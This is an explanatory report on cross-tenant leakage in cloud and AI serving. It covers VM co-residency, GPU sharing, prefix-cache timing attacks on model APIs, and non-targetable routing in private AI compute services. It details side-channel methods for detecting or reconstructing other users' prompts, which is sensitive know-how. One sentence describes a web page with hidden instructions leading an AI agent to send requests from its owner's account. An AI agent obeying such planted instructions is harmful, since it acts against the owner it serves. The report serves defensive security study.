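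Customers who rent a whole server still share the infrastructure around it. Microsoft notes that its dedicated hosts sit in the same data centers as ordinary ones and use the same network and storage systems. Software rules separate customers' traffic, but customers still share cables and switches, so an attacker elsewhere in the data center could still try to congest a link that the victim uses. Servers in a rack generally also share power equipment, so one fault can stop both a dedicated host and its neighbours.

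The customer still relies on the provider's control systems to decide where each VM runs and to keep the host exclusive. An error in those systems could put another customer's VM on the host. This risk falls outside the usual threat model.

A customer that rents dedicated hosts may still run other parts of its system on shared hardware. For example, a company might put its web servers on dedicated hosts but store its data in a managed database or run some code on a serverless platform, both of which share hardware with other customers.

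A dedicated host adds no separation between VMs that belong to the same customer. An intruder who breaks into a company's public web server may be on the same host as the VM that holds the company's encryption keys, and packing VMs tightly to avoid waste makes this more likely. Google lets customers use placement labels to keep sensitive VMs on separate hosts from the rest, but this requires more hosts.

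### Reserving cores instead of a whole server

Amazon also offers some protection to customers who share a host, by reserving processor cores for each VM. Current EC2 instances run on its Nitro System, which combines a small hypervisor with separate hardware for networking and storage. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, Nitro assigns each fixed-performance instance whole cores and its own memory at launch, and no other customer can use them until the instance stops. A c5.4xlarge instance, for example, gets 32 GiB of memory and eight cores, which appear as 16 vCPUs because each core runs two threads at once.

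Two VMs on different cores don't share the level-1 and level-2 caches, the small memories closest to each core. (The older A1 family is an exception, because its level-2 cache serves several cores.)

Reserved cores would have stopped the keystroke attack that Ristenpart and colleagues tested in 2009. Their VM detected short bursts of cache activity as someone typed in a neighbouring VM. On a laboratory machine, it missed 5% of keystrokes and timed the others to within about 13 milliseconds, precise enough for known methods of guessing passwords. But the attack worked only when the two VMs took turns on the same core, which reserved cores prevent. The researchers estimated that the VMs would share a core about a quarter of the time on EC2, where the hypervisor moved small VMs among four cores.

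AWS writes that its older instances, which use the Xen hypervisor, have the same protections. The small instances of 2008 can't have had them, since those instances moved between cores.

Reserving cores does not reserve the last-level cache. AWS acknowledges that some instance sizes use the same parts of this cache, though not simultaneously. This does not rule out an attack, because an attacker can learn from a cache without using it at the same time as the victim. Zhao and colleagues exploited the last-level cache on Cloud Run to recover most of the secret bits used to create a victim's signatures, but they did not show that the same attack would work on EC2.

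A customer can avoid this sharing by choosing a larger VM. On a typical Intel host with two processors, an instance half the size of the largest one fills a whole processor and has that processor's last-level cache to itself. Another customer may still occupy the other processor and share the path to memory that Varadarajan and colleagues used for their co-residency test, so an attacker might be able to confirm that the two VMs share a host even if cache attacks no longer worked.

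Amazon's cheapest instances, called burstable instances, have weaker separation because they take turns on the same cores. They suit programs that are idle most of the time. A host in the T3 family has 48 cores and can hold 192 of the smaller instances. Each instance appears to have one core with two threads, so an average of four VMs share each core. AWS says that the hypervisor clears the previous VM's traces from a core before another VM uses it, and that two burstable VMs never use a core at the same time.

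Customers can also protect a secret from the rest of their own system. A feature called Nitro Enclaves takes at least one core and some memory from a VM and uses them to run a separate VM, called an enclave. Someone who breaks into the original VM cannot directly access what the enclave holds.

Amazon has begun to prove parts of this isolation mathematically. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory on instances with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Engineers proved that the operations they verified, which start, run and shut down VMs, do not let one VM read or change another's private data. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, so a processor flaw could still leak data.

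### Leaking data through an old processor flaw

The 2025 work by Hertogh and colleagues used L1TF, an Intel processor flaw from 2018 that lets a VM read data in the level-1 cache of its core. Google and Amazon already kept different customers from sharing a core, but the hypervisor still ran on the customer's core. One of the attacker's threads made the hypervisor load a piece of the victim's memory into the cache, and the other thread read it. Keeping other customers off the core helped the attacker, because it put both threads on the same core, as the attack required. On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the victim's full key, and ten more attempts succeeded on a host that the researchers had deliberately loaded with other work.

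The researchers put both VMs on dedicated hosts that they had rented, with the providers' permission, so they didn't have to find a way to place one beside the other. On AWS, they could read some of the hypervisor's data but no customer's, because the hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space. AWS and Google both removed the flawed code that the attack used. Google also added a broader defense that isolates parts of the hypervisor's memory, and paid the researchers more than $150,000. AWS told customers that their data was not at risk and that they didn't need to do anything further.

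Even before the fixes, a customer on a dedicated host would have been safe from a stranger using this attack on either cloud. On a shared host, the customer's safety depended on a hypervisor detail they couldn't see.

### Which AI servers have room for a neighbour

AI companies mostly rent accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and each server holds several. A VM that uses all the GPUs in a server leaves none for another customer's GPU workload, but a VM that uses only one may share the server with several others.

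Google's specifications for sole-tenant nodes list how many GPUs each server has and how many VMs it can hold:

| Google machine family | GPUs per server | Most VMs per sole-tenant server |
|---|---|---|
| A3 Mega | 8 NVIDIA H100 | 1 |
| A3 High | 8 NVIDIA H100 | 8 |
| A2 Mega | 16 NVIDIA A100 (40 GB) | 1 |
| A2 Ultra | 8 NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 1 |
| A2 High | 8 NVIDIA A100 (40 GB) | 8 |
| G2 | 8 NVIDIA L4 | 8 |

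Google's A3 Mega and A3 High servers have the same number of GPUs, processor model and amount of memory, but an A3 Mega server takes one VM, while an A3 High server can hold eight, each with its own GPU. A customer renting one GPU on an A3 High server could therefore have up to seven neighbours.

The limits apply to servers that one customer has reserved, so they don't prove that an ordinary VM always runs alone, even in a family limited to one VM per server. Google could offer smaller sizes in that family on shared servers. It is safer to check whether the VM has as many GPUs as the server.

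Guaranteed exclusive use of a server adds little to the price for customers who need all eight of its GPUs. Google charges its premium for exclusivity only on processors and memory, not on GPUs. If processors and memory make up a fifth of a GPU server's price, a 10% premium on them adds 2% to the bill. A customer who needs only one H100, however, has to pay for all eight in the server.

Google doesn't offer sole-tenant nodes for several newer GPU families, including A3 Ultra, A4 and G4. Customers who rent those machines have to rely on a VM large enough to fill the server to keep other customers off it.

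### Where GPU customers share again

An attacker trying to share a server with a one-GPU VM faces the same placement problem as on ordinary cloud servers, but the pool of hosts is smaller and more expensive. Suppose a zone has 500 suitable GPU servers and the scheduler picks among them at random. By the earlier formula, the attacker needs about 255 VMs for a 40% chance of landing beside one victim, compared with 25,500 in a data center of 50,000 hosts. However, each attempt requires a GPU, and providers limit how many a customer can rent. Demand for GPUs may also leave few free on the victim's server.

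The placement rates measured on EC2, Azure and Google Cloud, including those from Cloud Run, all come from VMs and containers without GPUs. They are weak evidence of how a scheduler handles scarce and expensive accelerators, so the real odds of co-residency could be quite different.

If the attacker lands on the same server, a separate GPU protects the victim only partly. A program that serves an AI model also uses the server's CPUs and main memory to receive requests, decrypt them and prepare them for the GPU. Hertogh and colleagues stole a key from a web server's main memory, and a machine that serves a model may hold a similar key there, which an attacker could look for without accessing the GPU.

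The connections between devices may also leak information. GPUs and other accelerators reach the server's memory through a unit that translates addresses and keeps recent translations in a small cache. *IOTLB-SC* (2022) showed that one accelerator can observe another device's activity in this cache, including that of a GPU working on a database. Giving each customer a whole GPU doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the cache is outside the GPU. The paper didn't show how an attacker could get onto a stranger's server in a public cloud.

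Some services divide a single GPU among several customers or programs. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a GPU's processing units and memory into up to seven partitions. As with reserved processor cores, each user keeps a fixed part of the chip but shares the link to the server and the power supply. Other systems let programs take turns on the whole GPU, as burstable instances do on a core, so each user's safety depends on how thoroughly the system clears the GPU's memory and caches between turns.

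A laboratory test can show whether information leaks between partitions of a GPU, but researchers usually control both programs and choose where they run. The risk to a cloud customer also depends on whether the provider ever assigns partitions of one GPU to different customers. If each customer gets whole GPUs and partitions them itself, a leak exposes that customer's programs only to each other.

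A deliberate attack on placement seems most plausible on serverless GPU services, which start copies of a customer's container as demand rises, as Cloud Run does for ordinary programs. An attacker could try the launch schedule that worked on Cloud Run, but idle GPUs are expensive, so the provider has a reason to keep fewer of them ready and to allow each account fewer copies. A convincing demonstration would have to show containers from two unrelated accounts landing on the same server, or the same GPU, without the researchers placing them there.

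Customers who rent whole GPU servers still share the network with other customers. Large models often run on many servers that exchange data constantly, so congestion on one link can delay the whole job. To cause that congestion, an attacker needs a server that uses the same links but doesn't need to share a host with the victim. To keep other customers off those links, the victim would have to rent a whole section of the network as well as the servers.

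Renting exclusive hardware protects a company from the provider's other customers. But if the company uses that hardware to offer an AI model to the public, its own users share the same servers, and often the same running copy of the model.

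## Finding a victim's requests in a shared model API

Someone who uses an AI model through a provider's application programming interface (API) sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, without renting a machine. The provider runs many copies of the model, and each copy can process prompts from different customers at once. An attacker can therefore reach a victim's hardware by sending prompts, for a fraction of a cent, but it is much harder to tell when this has happened or to learn anything from it. In 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues found that seven commercial providers leaked whether another customer had recently sent a given text (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). Researchers have reconstructed other users' unknown prompts only on test systems.

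### How an inference service handles a request

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes the usual path of a request. A gateway receives it, and a router, often part of the gateway, picks a replica. A replica is one running copy of the model on one or more accelerators, with its own queue and scheduler. The replica first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

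A replica processes requests in steps. Each step handles one batch, which can contain pieces of several customers' requests, and all of them finish the step together. The software limits how many tokens fit in a step. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports a default limit between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. A prompt over the limit takes several steps, and the requests behind it wait. Some services run prefill and answer generation on separate machines, so a request can share batches with different requests in each phase.

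For each token in a prompt, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values. These depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin the same way have the same results up to the point where they differ. A prefix cache stores the results so that the model can reuse them for a later prompt with the same opening. This reuse is called a cache hit, and it makes the reply start sooner.

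vLLM divides the stored results into blocks of 16 tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule by which serving programs label the blocks:

h₀ = H(block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j).

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each label depends on all the text up to the end of its block, but not on who sent it. Unless the provider adds something that identifies the customer, one customer's request can reuse results from another's.

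### The three tasks for an attacker who can only send prompts

An attacker still has to locate the victim, get next to the victim and confirm it, but each task changes.

An attacker can narrow the search by the victim's region and choice of model, as attackers on EC2 did by zone and instance type. The victim's location is then the replica processing the current request. This location goes out of date within seconds, because the next request may go to another replica. However, the victim's text can stay in a replica's prefix cache for minutes or hours, so an attacker can also look for it after the request has finished.

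An attacker using a shared model API sends prompts instead of launching VMs. The attacker chooses each prompt's model, region, timing, length and opening words, but can't run code on the host. The attacker therefore can't take the measurements of processor caches, memory and clocks that revealed a shared host in earlier attacks.

Instead of a co-residency test, the attacker has to rely on what the API returns, mainly the time until the first token arrives. A delay might mean that another customer's request is keeping the replica busy. An unusually fast reply might mean that the text was already in the cache because someone had sent it earlier. The cache test works even if the two requests don't overlap, but it doesn't show who sent the text.

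### Random routing over R replicas

Suppose a service has R replicas and its router picks one at random for every request. By the earlier formula for random VM placement, the chance that at least one of an attacker's k requests reaches the victim's replica is

1 − (1 − 1/R)^k.

With 200 replicas and 200 requests, the chance is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A 95% chance takes 598 requests.

These requests cost almost nothing. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prompt caching* lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for short prompts to Claude Haiku 5.5. At those prices, 200 prompts of 64 tokens with one-token replies cost about a seventh of a cent. On Claude Fable 5.2, they cost about 11 cents.

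The 63% figure holds only if all 200 requests run at the same time as the victim's. Suppose instead that the victim's request runs for ten seconds at an unknown time within an hour, and the attacker spreads 200 one-second requests evenly over that hour. An attacker's request overlaps with the victim's only if it starts within a particular 11-second window. On average, about 0.6 requests (200 × 11/3,600) do so, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of being on the right replica, so the overall chance is about 0.3%.

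To get back to 63%, the attacker would have to send about 200 requests in every 11-second window, or 65,000 in the hour. That would still cost only about 45 cents on Haiku and $36 on Fable, although 1,100 requests a minute might exceed the account's rate limit.

The main obstacle is therefore identifying the victim's replica, not paying for requests. If an attacker sends 200 requests to a service with 200 replicas, an average of one reaches the victim's replica, and the attacker doesn't know which one. Every other customer's traffic also affects the response times. In the VM attacks, researchers could make a victim's website busy and watch for the effect, but an attacker usually can't make a particular person send a prompt. Even if the attacker identified the right replica, the victim's next request would have only a 1-in-200 chance of returning to it.

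### Why prompts with the same opening end up together

Random routing wastes much of the prefix cache. If only one of 200 replicas has stored a text, a randomly routed request with the same opening has a 0.5% chance of reaching it. Many routers therefore favor replicas that already hold the start of a prompt. Sun and Xiao list such cache-aware routers for the open-source serving projects vLLM, SGLang and llm-d, and for NVIDIA's Dynamo.

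The router in their own test system calculates a score for each replica and picks the lowest:

score = tokens waiting for prefill + tokens in the new prompt − w × tokens already in the cache.

The weight w sets how much a cache match counts. With w = 1 and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, suppose replica A holds the first 6,000 tokens and has 5,000 tokens of other work waiting, so its score is 7,000. Replica B holds none of the prompt and has 2,000 tokens waiting, so its score is 10,000. The router picks A, although A is busier. If A's waiting work grew to 9,000 tokens, its score would rise to 11,000 and the prompt would go to B.

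This brings back a form of placement locality, based on the prompt's opening instead of the launch time. In one of Sun and Xiao's experiments, eight requests with the same opening arrived within a few milliseconds of each other at a service with four replicas. They reached between 2.1 and 3.1 replicas on average, while random routing would have spread them over 3.6. The effect also appeared in ordinary cache use on eight replicas, where 78% of the reused tokens belonged to requests that the router would have sent to a different replica without a cache match.

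An attacker who knows how the victim's prompt begins could copy that opening. If this narrowed the possible replicas from 200 to four, the chance that at least one of ten requests would reach the victim's replica would rise from 5% to 94%.

On a commercial service, copying the opening of a stranger's prompt would help an attacker reach the same machine only if the router treats all customers alike. OpenAI's documentation confirms that cached results sit on individual machines and that, within one organization and region, the router chooses a machine based partly on a hash of the prompt's first tokens. Traffic above about 15 requests per minute can spill over to other machines. The documentation does not specify whether the same opening from two different organizations leads to the same machine.

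A shared opening also tends to identify a group of users. Every prompt sent through the same chatbot starts with the same hidden instructions, so copying them puts the attacker near all of its users. The history of a long private conversation would identify one user, but an attacker who already has that text can learn little more than whether and when someone sent it.

### The 2024 audit of commercial APIs

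Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so it was practically impossible for a stranger to have sent the same text. From one account, representing the victim, they sent a prompt once, five times or 25 times. From another, representing the attacker, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and set a stricter limit when they ran several tests.

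Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer's prompt sped up the response to another's. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organization, as the companies' documentation stated.

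A single response time was useful but unreliable evidence of a cache hit. Detection scored around 0.8 on most services, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Scores fell toward 0.5 when the prompt or the shared opening was short. DeepSeek's cache produced no measurable difference in speed, although its API reported how many tokens had come from the cache.

The audit also provides rare evidence of how live services route requests. For most of the leaking services, the attacker's account could detect a prompt that the victim had sent only once. For the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, the victim had to send 25 copies. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services may have sent requests at random to servers with separate caches. In that case, the formula for reaching a replica applies to the victim's copies. With 25 servers, the attacker's request would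 have a 4% chance of finding the text if the victim sent one copy, and a 64% chance if the victim sent 25. Random routing would have partly protected customers who sent a text only once. The other services may have had few servers, shared one cache among them, or sent matching prompts to the same server.

Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt in practice because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong guess would have ruined the rest of the reconstruction. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the first attempt put the guessed text into the cache.

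An attacker could have used the leak only to check a specific guess. To reveal anything about a particular person, the guess would have to include something that identified them, such as a form letter with their name and account number. Gu and colleagues thought that such templates, with a few private details to fill in, might be easier targets than free text.

The researchers notified the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model before the paper came out.

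### Reconstructing prompts on a single GPU

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered the text of other users' prompts on a test system. They ran Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU with SGLang. Under the scheduling rule they studied, SGLang prioritized waiting requests that could reuse more of the cache. An attacker could therefore tell from the order of the replies which guesses matched a stored prompt, and recover the prompt one token at a time.

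| What the attacker already knew | What the attacker recovered | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt template | All or part of the user's input | 99% |
| The user's input | The prompt template | 98% |
| Nothing about the prompt | The prompt | 95% |

In one example, an attacker who knew the template learned a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests in total.

These results depended on users sharing a cache, the attacker knowing how the server scheduled requests and managed its memory, and the victim's text staying in memory long enough. Each request from the attacker or another user took up more of that memory, so the server would delete old entries sooner.

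With only one GPU, the attacker did not have to locate the victim. If the same text were on one of 200 replicas with random routing, a correct guess would match only once in 200 attempts on average, so a failed attempt would be almost no evidence that the guess was wrong. The attacker would need 598 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching the right replica, and by then the attacker's own guesses would be in most of the caches. Cache-aware routing would remove part of this protection, because a guess that began with the same text as the victim's request would tend to go to the replica that held that text.

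The number of guesses an attacker needs also depends on the smallest piece of a prompt that the cache can match. SGLang can match prompts token by token, whereas vLLM matches whole blocks. If each token has ten plausible values, an attacker needs at most 160 guesses to find 16 tokens one at a time, but up to 10^16 if the whole block has to be right at once.

Current commercial services are stricter still. On OpenAI's recent models, a match must cover at least 1,024 tokens and end at a fixed boundary, usually the end of a message. Anthropic requires everything up to a marked point to be identical. Under these rules, an attacker could check a short list of complete candidate texts but could not easily reconstruct an unknown text piece by piece.

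### Sensing another customer's request

When a request hits the cache, the replica skips part of its work, so the requests queued behind that one also finish earlier. Sun and Xiao measured this with vLLM on an otherwise idle NVIDIA L40S GPU. When one request reused 1,024 tokens, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker could detect the hit from the timing of unrelated requests, even if the provider delayed the reply to the request that used the cache.

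The researchers express their results as an advantage, the rate at which the attacker correctly reports a text as cached minus the rate at which the attacker wrongly does so. Guessing gives 0 and always being right gives 1. They replayed recorded traffic from a real service to one replica, at up to half its capacity. A single attempt detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. Texts of 4,096 tokens or more remained detectable behind a cache-aware router with two or four replicas. When the router ignored the cache, one attempt revealed only what was cached on the replica it reached.

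The method needs a brief quiet period in which no other customer's request arrives. If such requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that a period of w seconds stays clear is

e^(−λw).

The shortest usable period on Sun and Xiao's GPU was about 22 milliseconds. A period that long is free of other requests about 80% of the time at ten requests per second, 11% of the time at 100, and almost never at 1,000. They count all requests arriving at a service's entrance, even if it has several replicas, so their method would rarely find a usable period on a busy commercial API.

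In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao looked for this kind of interference on three live services. Their experiment is probably the closest equivalent so far to a co-residency test. In each trial, one request contained either a 64-token prompt or a new prompt of about 100,000 tokens or more. They then tried to tell which prompt it contained, first from that request's own response time and then from the response times of short requests sent just after it.

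| Service | Advantage from the request's own timing | Advantage from a later request's timing | 95% upper bound for the later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The long prompt clearly delayed its own reply but had no detectable effect on replies to other requests. Either the services keep requests from slowing each other down or the requests were usually on different replicas, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If one later request in 200 had reached the same replica as the long prompt and revealed it perfectly, the average advantage would have been 0.005, too small for this test to detect.

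To bring the requests together, the researchers repeated the test with a shared opening of at least 1,280 tokens. The services reported that every request reused the cached opening. On OpenAI, this meant that each request ran on a machine holding it. The researchers still detected no effect, but they ran only about 200 trials per service, and the upper bound on OpenAI was 0.138, so they could have missed a modest leak. They tested one small model from each provider, and the results may not apply to other models.

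Sharing a batch may also leak information through the model's numerical output, which can change slightly depending on the other requests in the batch. Sun and Xiao cite research on this by Foerster and colleagues and by Yona and colleagues, but Sun and Xiao's own defense doesn't cover it.

### Who shares a cache now

The main providers now separate their prefix caches by customer:

| Service | Who can share a cache | How long entries last |
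|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes by default on recent models |
| Claude on Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace, a subdivision of an organization | 5 minutes by default, renewed with each use |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service | One organization | 5 minutes by default, renewed with each use |
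| Azure OpenAI | One Azure subscription | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours with extended storage |

The Azure details come from Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation. Customers who run their own servers can add a secret value, called a salt, to vLLM's cache labels, so that only requests with the same salt share results.

This separation blocks the leak that the 2024 audit found, in which one organization detected another's prompts, but it does little to protect people who share an account from each other. There, an attacker may not need to measure response times, because OpenAI and Anthropic report the number of cached tokens with each response and charge less for them. OpenAI advises companies that serve many customers through one organization to give each customer a separate cache key, and says this helps prevent customers from probing each other's prompts.

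Some companies resell access to a model and send all their customers' prompts through one account, so the provider sees those customers as one. The same happened on AWS Lambda when companies ran their customers' code under a single account. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have observed such resellers. An outsider with a stolen API key could also send requests from the victim's account. An attacker could also hide malicious instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that followed them would send requests from its owner's account.

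On their test system, Sun and Xiao measured how much separating the cache by account helps when the attacker is in the victim's account. When requests shared their first 7,168 tokens, they found no difference from a cache with no separation.

Giving each user a separate cache would fix this but reduce reuse. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, since different users rarely send the same long text. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending all sharing between users removes most of the cache's efficiency gains. The loss depends on what people send. In Sun and Xiao's experiments, separating the cache by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache when most reuse came from continuing conversations, but only 80% when many accounts asked about the same documents.

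The proposed alternative keeps one shared cache and delays the reply to a cache hit until about when it would have arrived without the cache. In tests on up to eight replicas, this kept about 98% of the throughput at full load and reduced the attacker's estimated advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The delay protects only the timing of the delayed request, so it suits only services where customers can't detect each other's load.

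### What researchers have achieved on live services

| Step | On live services | On test systems |
|---|---|---|
| Using a shared opening to reach the same machine | Documented by OpenAI within an organization, but not confirmed between strangers | Yes, with cache-aware routers |
| Detecting another customer's current load | No effect found on three services in 2026 | Yes, through changes in waiting time |
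| Checking whether another customer sent a known text | Yes, at seven providers in 2024, several of which have since made changes | Yes |
| Reconstructing an unknown prompt | Gu and colleagues tried without success | Yes, on one GPU |

In the live experiments, the researchers controlled both the victim's and the attacker's requests, so they always knew what to look for. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the full attack on a commercial API. That would require an outsider to pick a particular person, find the replica handling that person's request and learn something from sharing it.

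## Routing that prevents a chosen user from being targeted

Outsiders who send prompts to a shared model can't see each other's, but an attacker who has broken into one of the provider's servers can read the prompts it handles, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can answer. To target a chosen user, this attacker needs no side channel, only a way to get that user's requests sent to the compromised server. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to prevent such targeting. It introduced the service in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Google and Meta have since built similar services. The large general-purpose model APIs appear to offer nothing comparable.

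### An attacker inside the provider

The VM studies treated the provider as trusted and the attacker as another customer, who had to get onto the victim's host. Apple assumes that an attacker may already control part of the service and will try to steer the victim to that part. Under the non-targetability requirement in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, nobody should be able to target a particular user's data without attempting a broad compromise of the system, which Apple expects to detect. The requirement covers even attackers who tamper with servers before delivery or get into a data center.

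Apple photographs the components of each server and seals the server with a tamper switch, but it accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might still extract data while the server is processing it. Non-targetability limits the attacker's choice of whose data that is, which makes a leak less useful. The security firm Trail of Bits called the idea new to machine learning in *PCC* (2024) and noted that it also mitigates hardware leaks.

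### How Apple separates a request from its sender

Apple calls its method target diffusion. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse engineered the software on Apple's devices and traced a request through the system.

The device first proves to an identity service that it may use Private Cloud Compute and receives a long-lived token. It later exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, and each request uses one. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, found that a device stores about 50 one-time tokens and that they expire after about 12 hours.

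Apple signs both kinds of token without seeing them, using a technique called a blind signature. In simplified form, Apple has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. The device picks a token t and a random number r, and sends Apple

t × r^e mod N.

Apple raises this to the power d, which gives t^d × r mod N. The device divides by r to get t^d, a valid signature on t. When t appears later, anyone can check the signature with the public key, but Apple can't tell which device t belongs to because it never saw t when signing.

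The tokens would achieve little if Apple could see the user's IP address, so after the identity check the device sends everything through a relay that another company runs, such as Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay can see the user's address but can't decrypt the request, which it forwards from its own address to Apple's servers for processing.

Apple's load balancer can't read the prompt. It gets only a one-time token and the information it needs to find the right model, and neither identifies the user or device. It replies with a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. The device checks that each node has a valid certificate and runs software listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it. Since the load balancer can't identify the user, it can't give a targeted user a special set of nodes.

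### What an attacker with ten nodes would see

Suppose the service has n nodes, an attacker controls c of them, and the device encrypts each request to s nodes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the s nodes is compromised is

1 − C(n − c, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s nodes from n. With 1,000 nodes, ten of them compromised, and five able to read each request, the chance is about 4.9%. It would be 40% if the device encrypted to 50 nodes, and 100% if it encrypted to all of them.

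Only one of the five nodes processes the request. If the load balancer is uncompromised and chooses evenly among them, the attacker reads 1% of requests. To read the full 4.9%, the attacker would also need to control the load balancer and send each request to a compromised node whenever one could decrypt it.

An attacker with that much control could also put compromised nodes in every set. But this would affect all users, because the load balancer can't tell them apart. Apple also says that outsiders can check the selection statistically. In the example, each node should appear in 0.5% of sets, or about 50 times in a sample of 10,000. A node that appeared 100 times would be about seven standard deviations above that. A real audit would be less clear-cut, because the load balancer favors available nodes, so some will appear more often even without an attack.

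Now suppose the service handles 100 million requests a day, ten of them from the victim. With an honest load balancer, the attacker reads a million requests a day, including about one from the victim every ten days. Over ten days, the attacker has a 63% chance of reading at least one of the victim's requests, but it will be mixed in with ten million others and have no name attached.

Target diffusion protects much less against an attacker who isn't targeting a particular user. Leaking a million private prompts a day would be a serious breach, and Apple relies on its hardware checks to make such a breach unlikely.

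### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service with the same basic parts. Other companies run relays that hide the user's address, and a separate server exchanges the device's credentials for an anonymous token. The main difference is in the encryption. The device checks a frontend server and connects to it, and the frontend passes the request to other servers, which check one another. An Apple device limits each request to a small set of nodes. Google describes no equivalent, so the user relies on Google's internal checks for every server after the frontend.

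The security firm NCC Group assessed Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025 and found that timing in the relay could unmask users under certain conditions, as The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise, but its claim that picking out one user's data is "computationally infeasible" is too strong. NCC Group (2025) also noted that its coverage of several components, including the relay, was limited.

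Meta uses Private Processing to summarize WhatsApp messages and suggest replies, among other things. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), a load balancer picks a machine without knowing who the user is. The user's device then sets up an encrypted session with a confidential VM on that machine. The processor encrypts the VM's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it.

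For some features, later requests go straight to the chosen machine and may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. Meta says that random selection, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of machines to choose from still prevent targeting. Without the retry limits, an attacker who could make a device reconnect repeatedly would eventually get it onto a compromised machine.

Meta acknowledges that each confidential VM in its system still serves several people, so an attacker who breaks into one could reach other users' messages. It also notes that the memory protection in its AMD processors isn't meant to stop cache side-channel attacks, so Meta has to address those with other measures.

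Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) listed 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Two medium-severity findings concerned key changes that could reveal who a user was. If a provider gives one person a unique key, every request using it identifies that person, however good the cryptography is. Meta now has Fastly distribute the public keys, so Meta can't easily send a chosen user a special one. Trail of Bits also pointed out that someone could target users by region.

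### What cryptography enforces and what users have to trust

| Protection | What enforces it | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens don't reveal the user | Blind signatures or similar cryptography | Everyone gets the same signing key |
| The relay can't read prompts | Encryption | The device has the right public key |
| The provider can't see the user's address | The relay removes it | The relay and the provider don't share records |
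| Only approved software gets the prompt | Signed proof of what a machine is running | The hardware maker, and whoever inspects the software |
| The load balancer doesn't favor compromised machines | It has no information about the user | Someone checks its choices |
| Machines delete the prompt afterward | Software | The software works as described |

All three companies rely on outside relays, some of which have the same owner. Fastly works for Apple and Meta, and Bender confirms in *Supporting Google Private AI Compute with Privacy-Preserving Edge Infrastructure* that it supports Google's service too. An intruder at Fastly would see users' addresses but not their prompts, and would need help from inside one of the other companies to match addresses to prompts.

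Apple's software is the easiest to check because Apple publishes the programs its nodes run. But Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers can't rebuild those programs from source code to confirm that the two match. Google publishes only digital fingerprints of its programs, and in 2025 it still planned to let outside experts inspect the proof that its servers send to devices.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's system didn't fully follow its own design. Each one-time token comes with a random salt that ties it to the device's long-lived token:

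one-time token's number = SHA256(long-lived token, salt),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function. A node apparently receives all three, so a compromised node could tell which requests came from the same device. The long-lived token lasts at least several days. If one prompt contained the user's name, the attacker could attach that name to every other request from the device that reached a compromised node. In the earlier example, that is only 1% of them.

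The researchers found other lapses that mattered more for controlling access than for privacy. They could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and Apple's servers accepted one-time tokens from one device together with a long-lived token from another.

A more basic objection is that Apple makes the hardware, runs the service and certifies that the hardware is genuine. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open-source alternative in which Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the machines, so that a provider can't vouch for itself. Apple has moved partly in this direction. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) announced that some requests would run on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centers. Apple still requires non-targetability there and records every machine in a ledger that nobody can secretly alter. For parts that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers.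 It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

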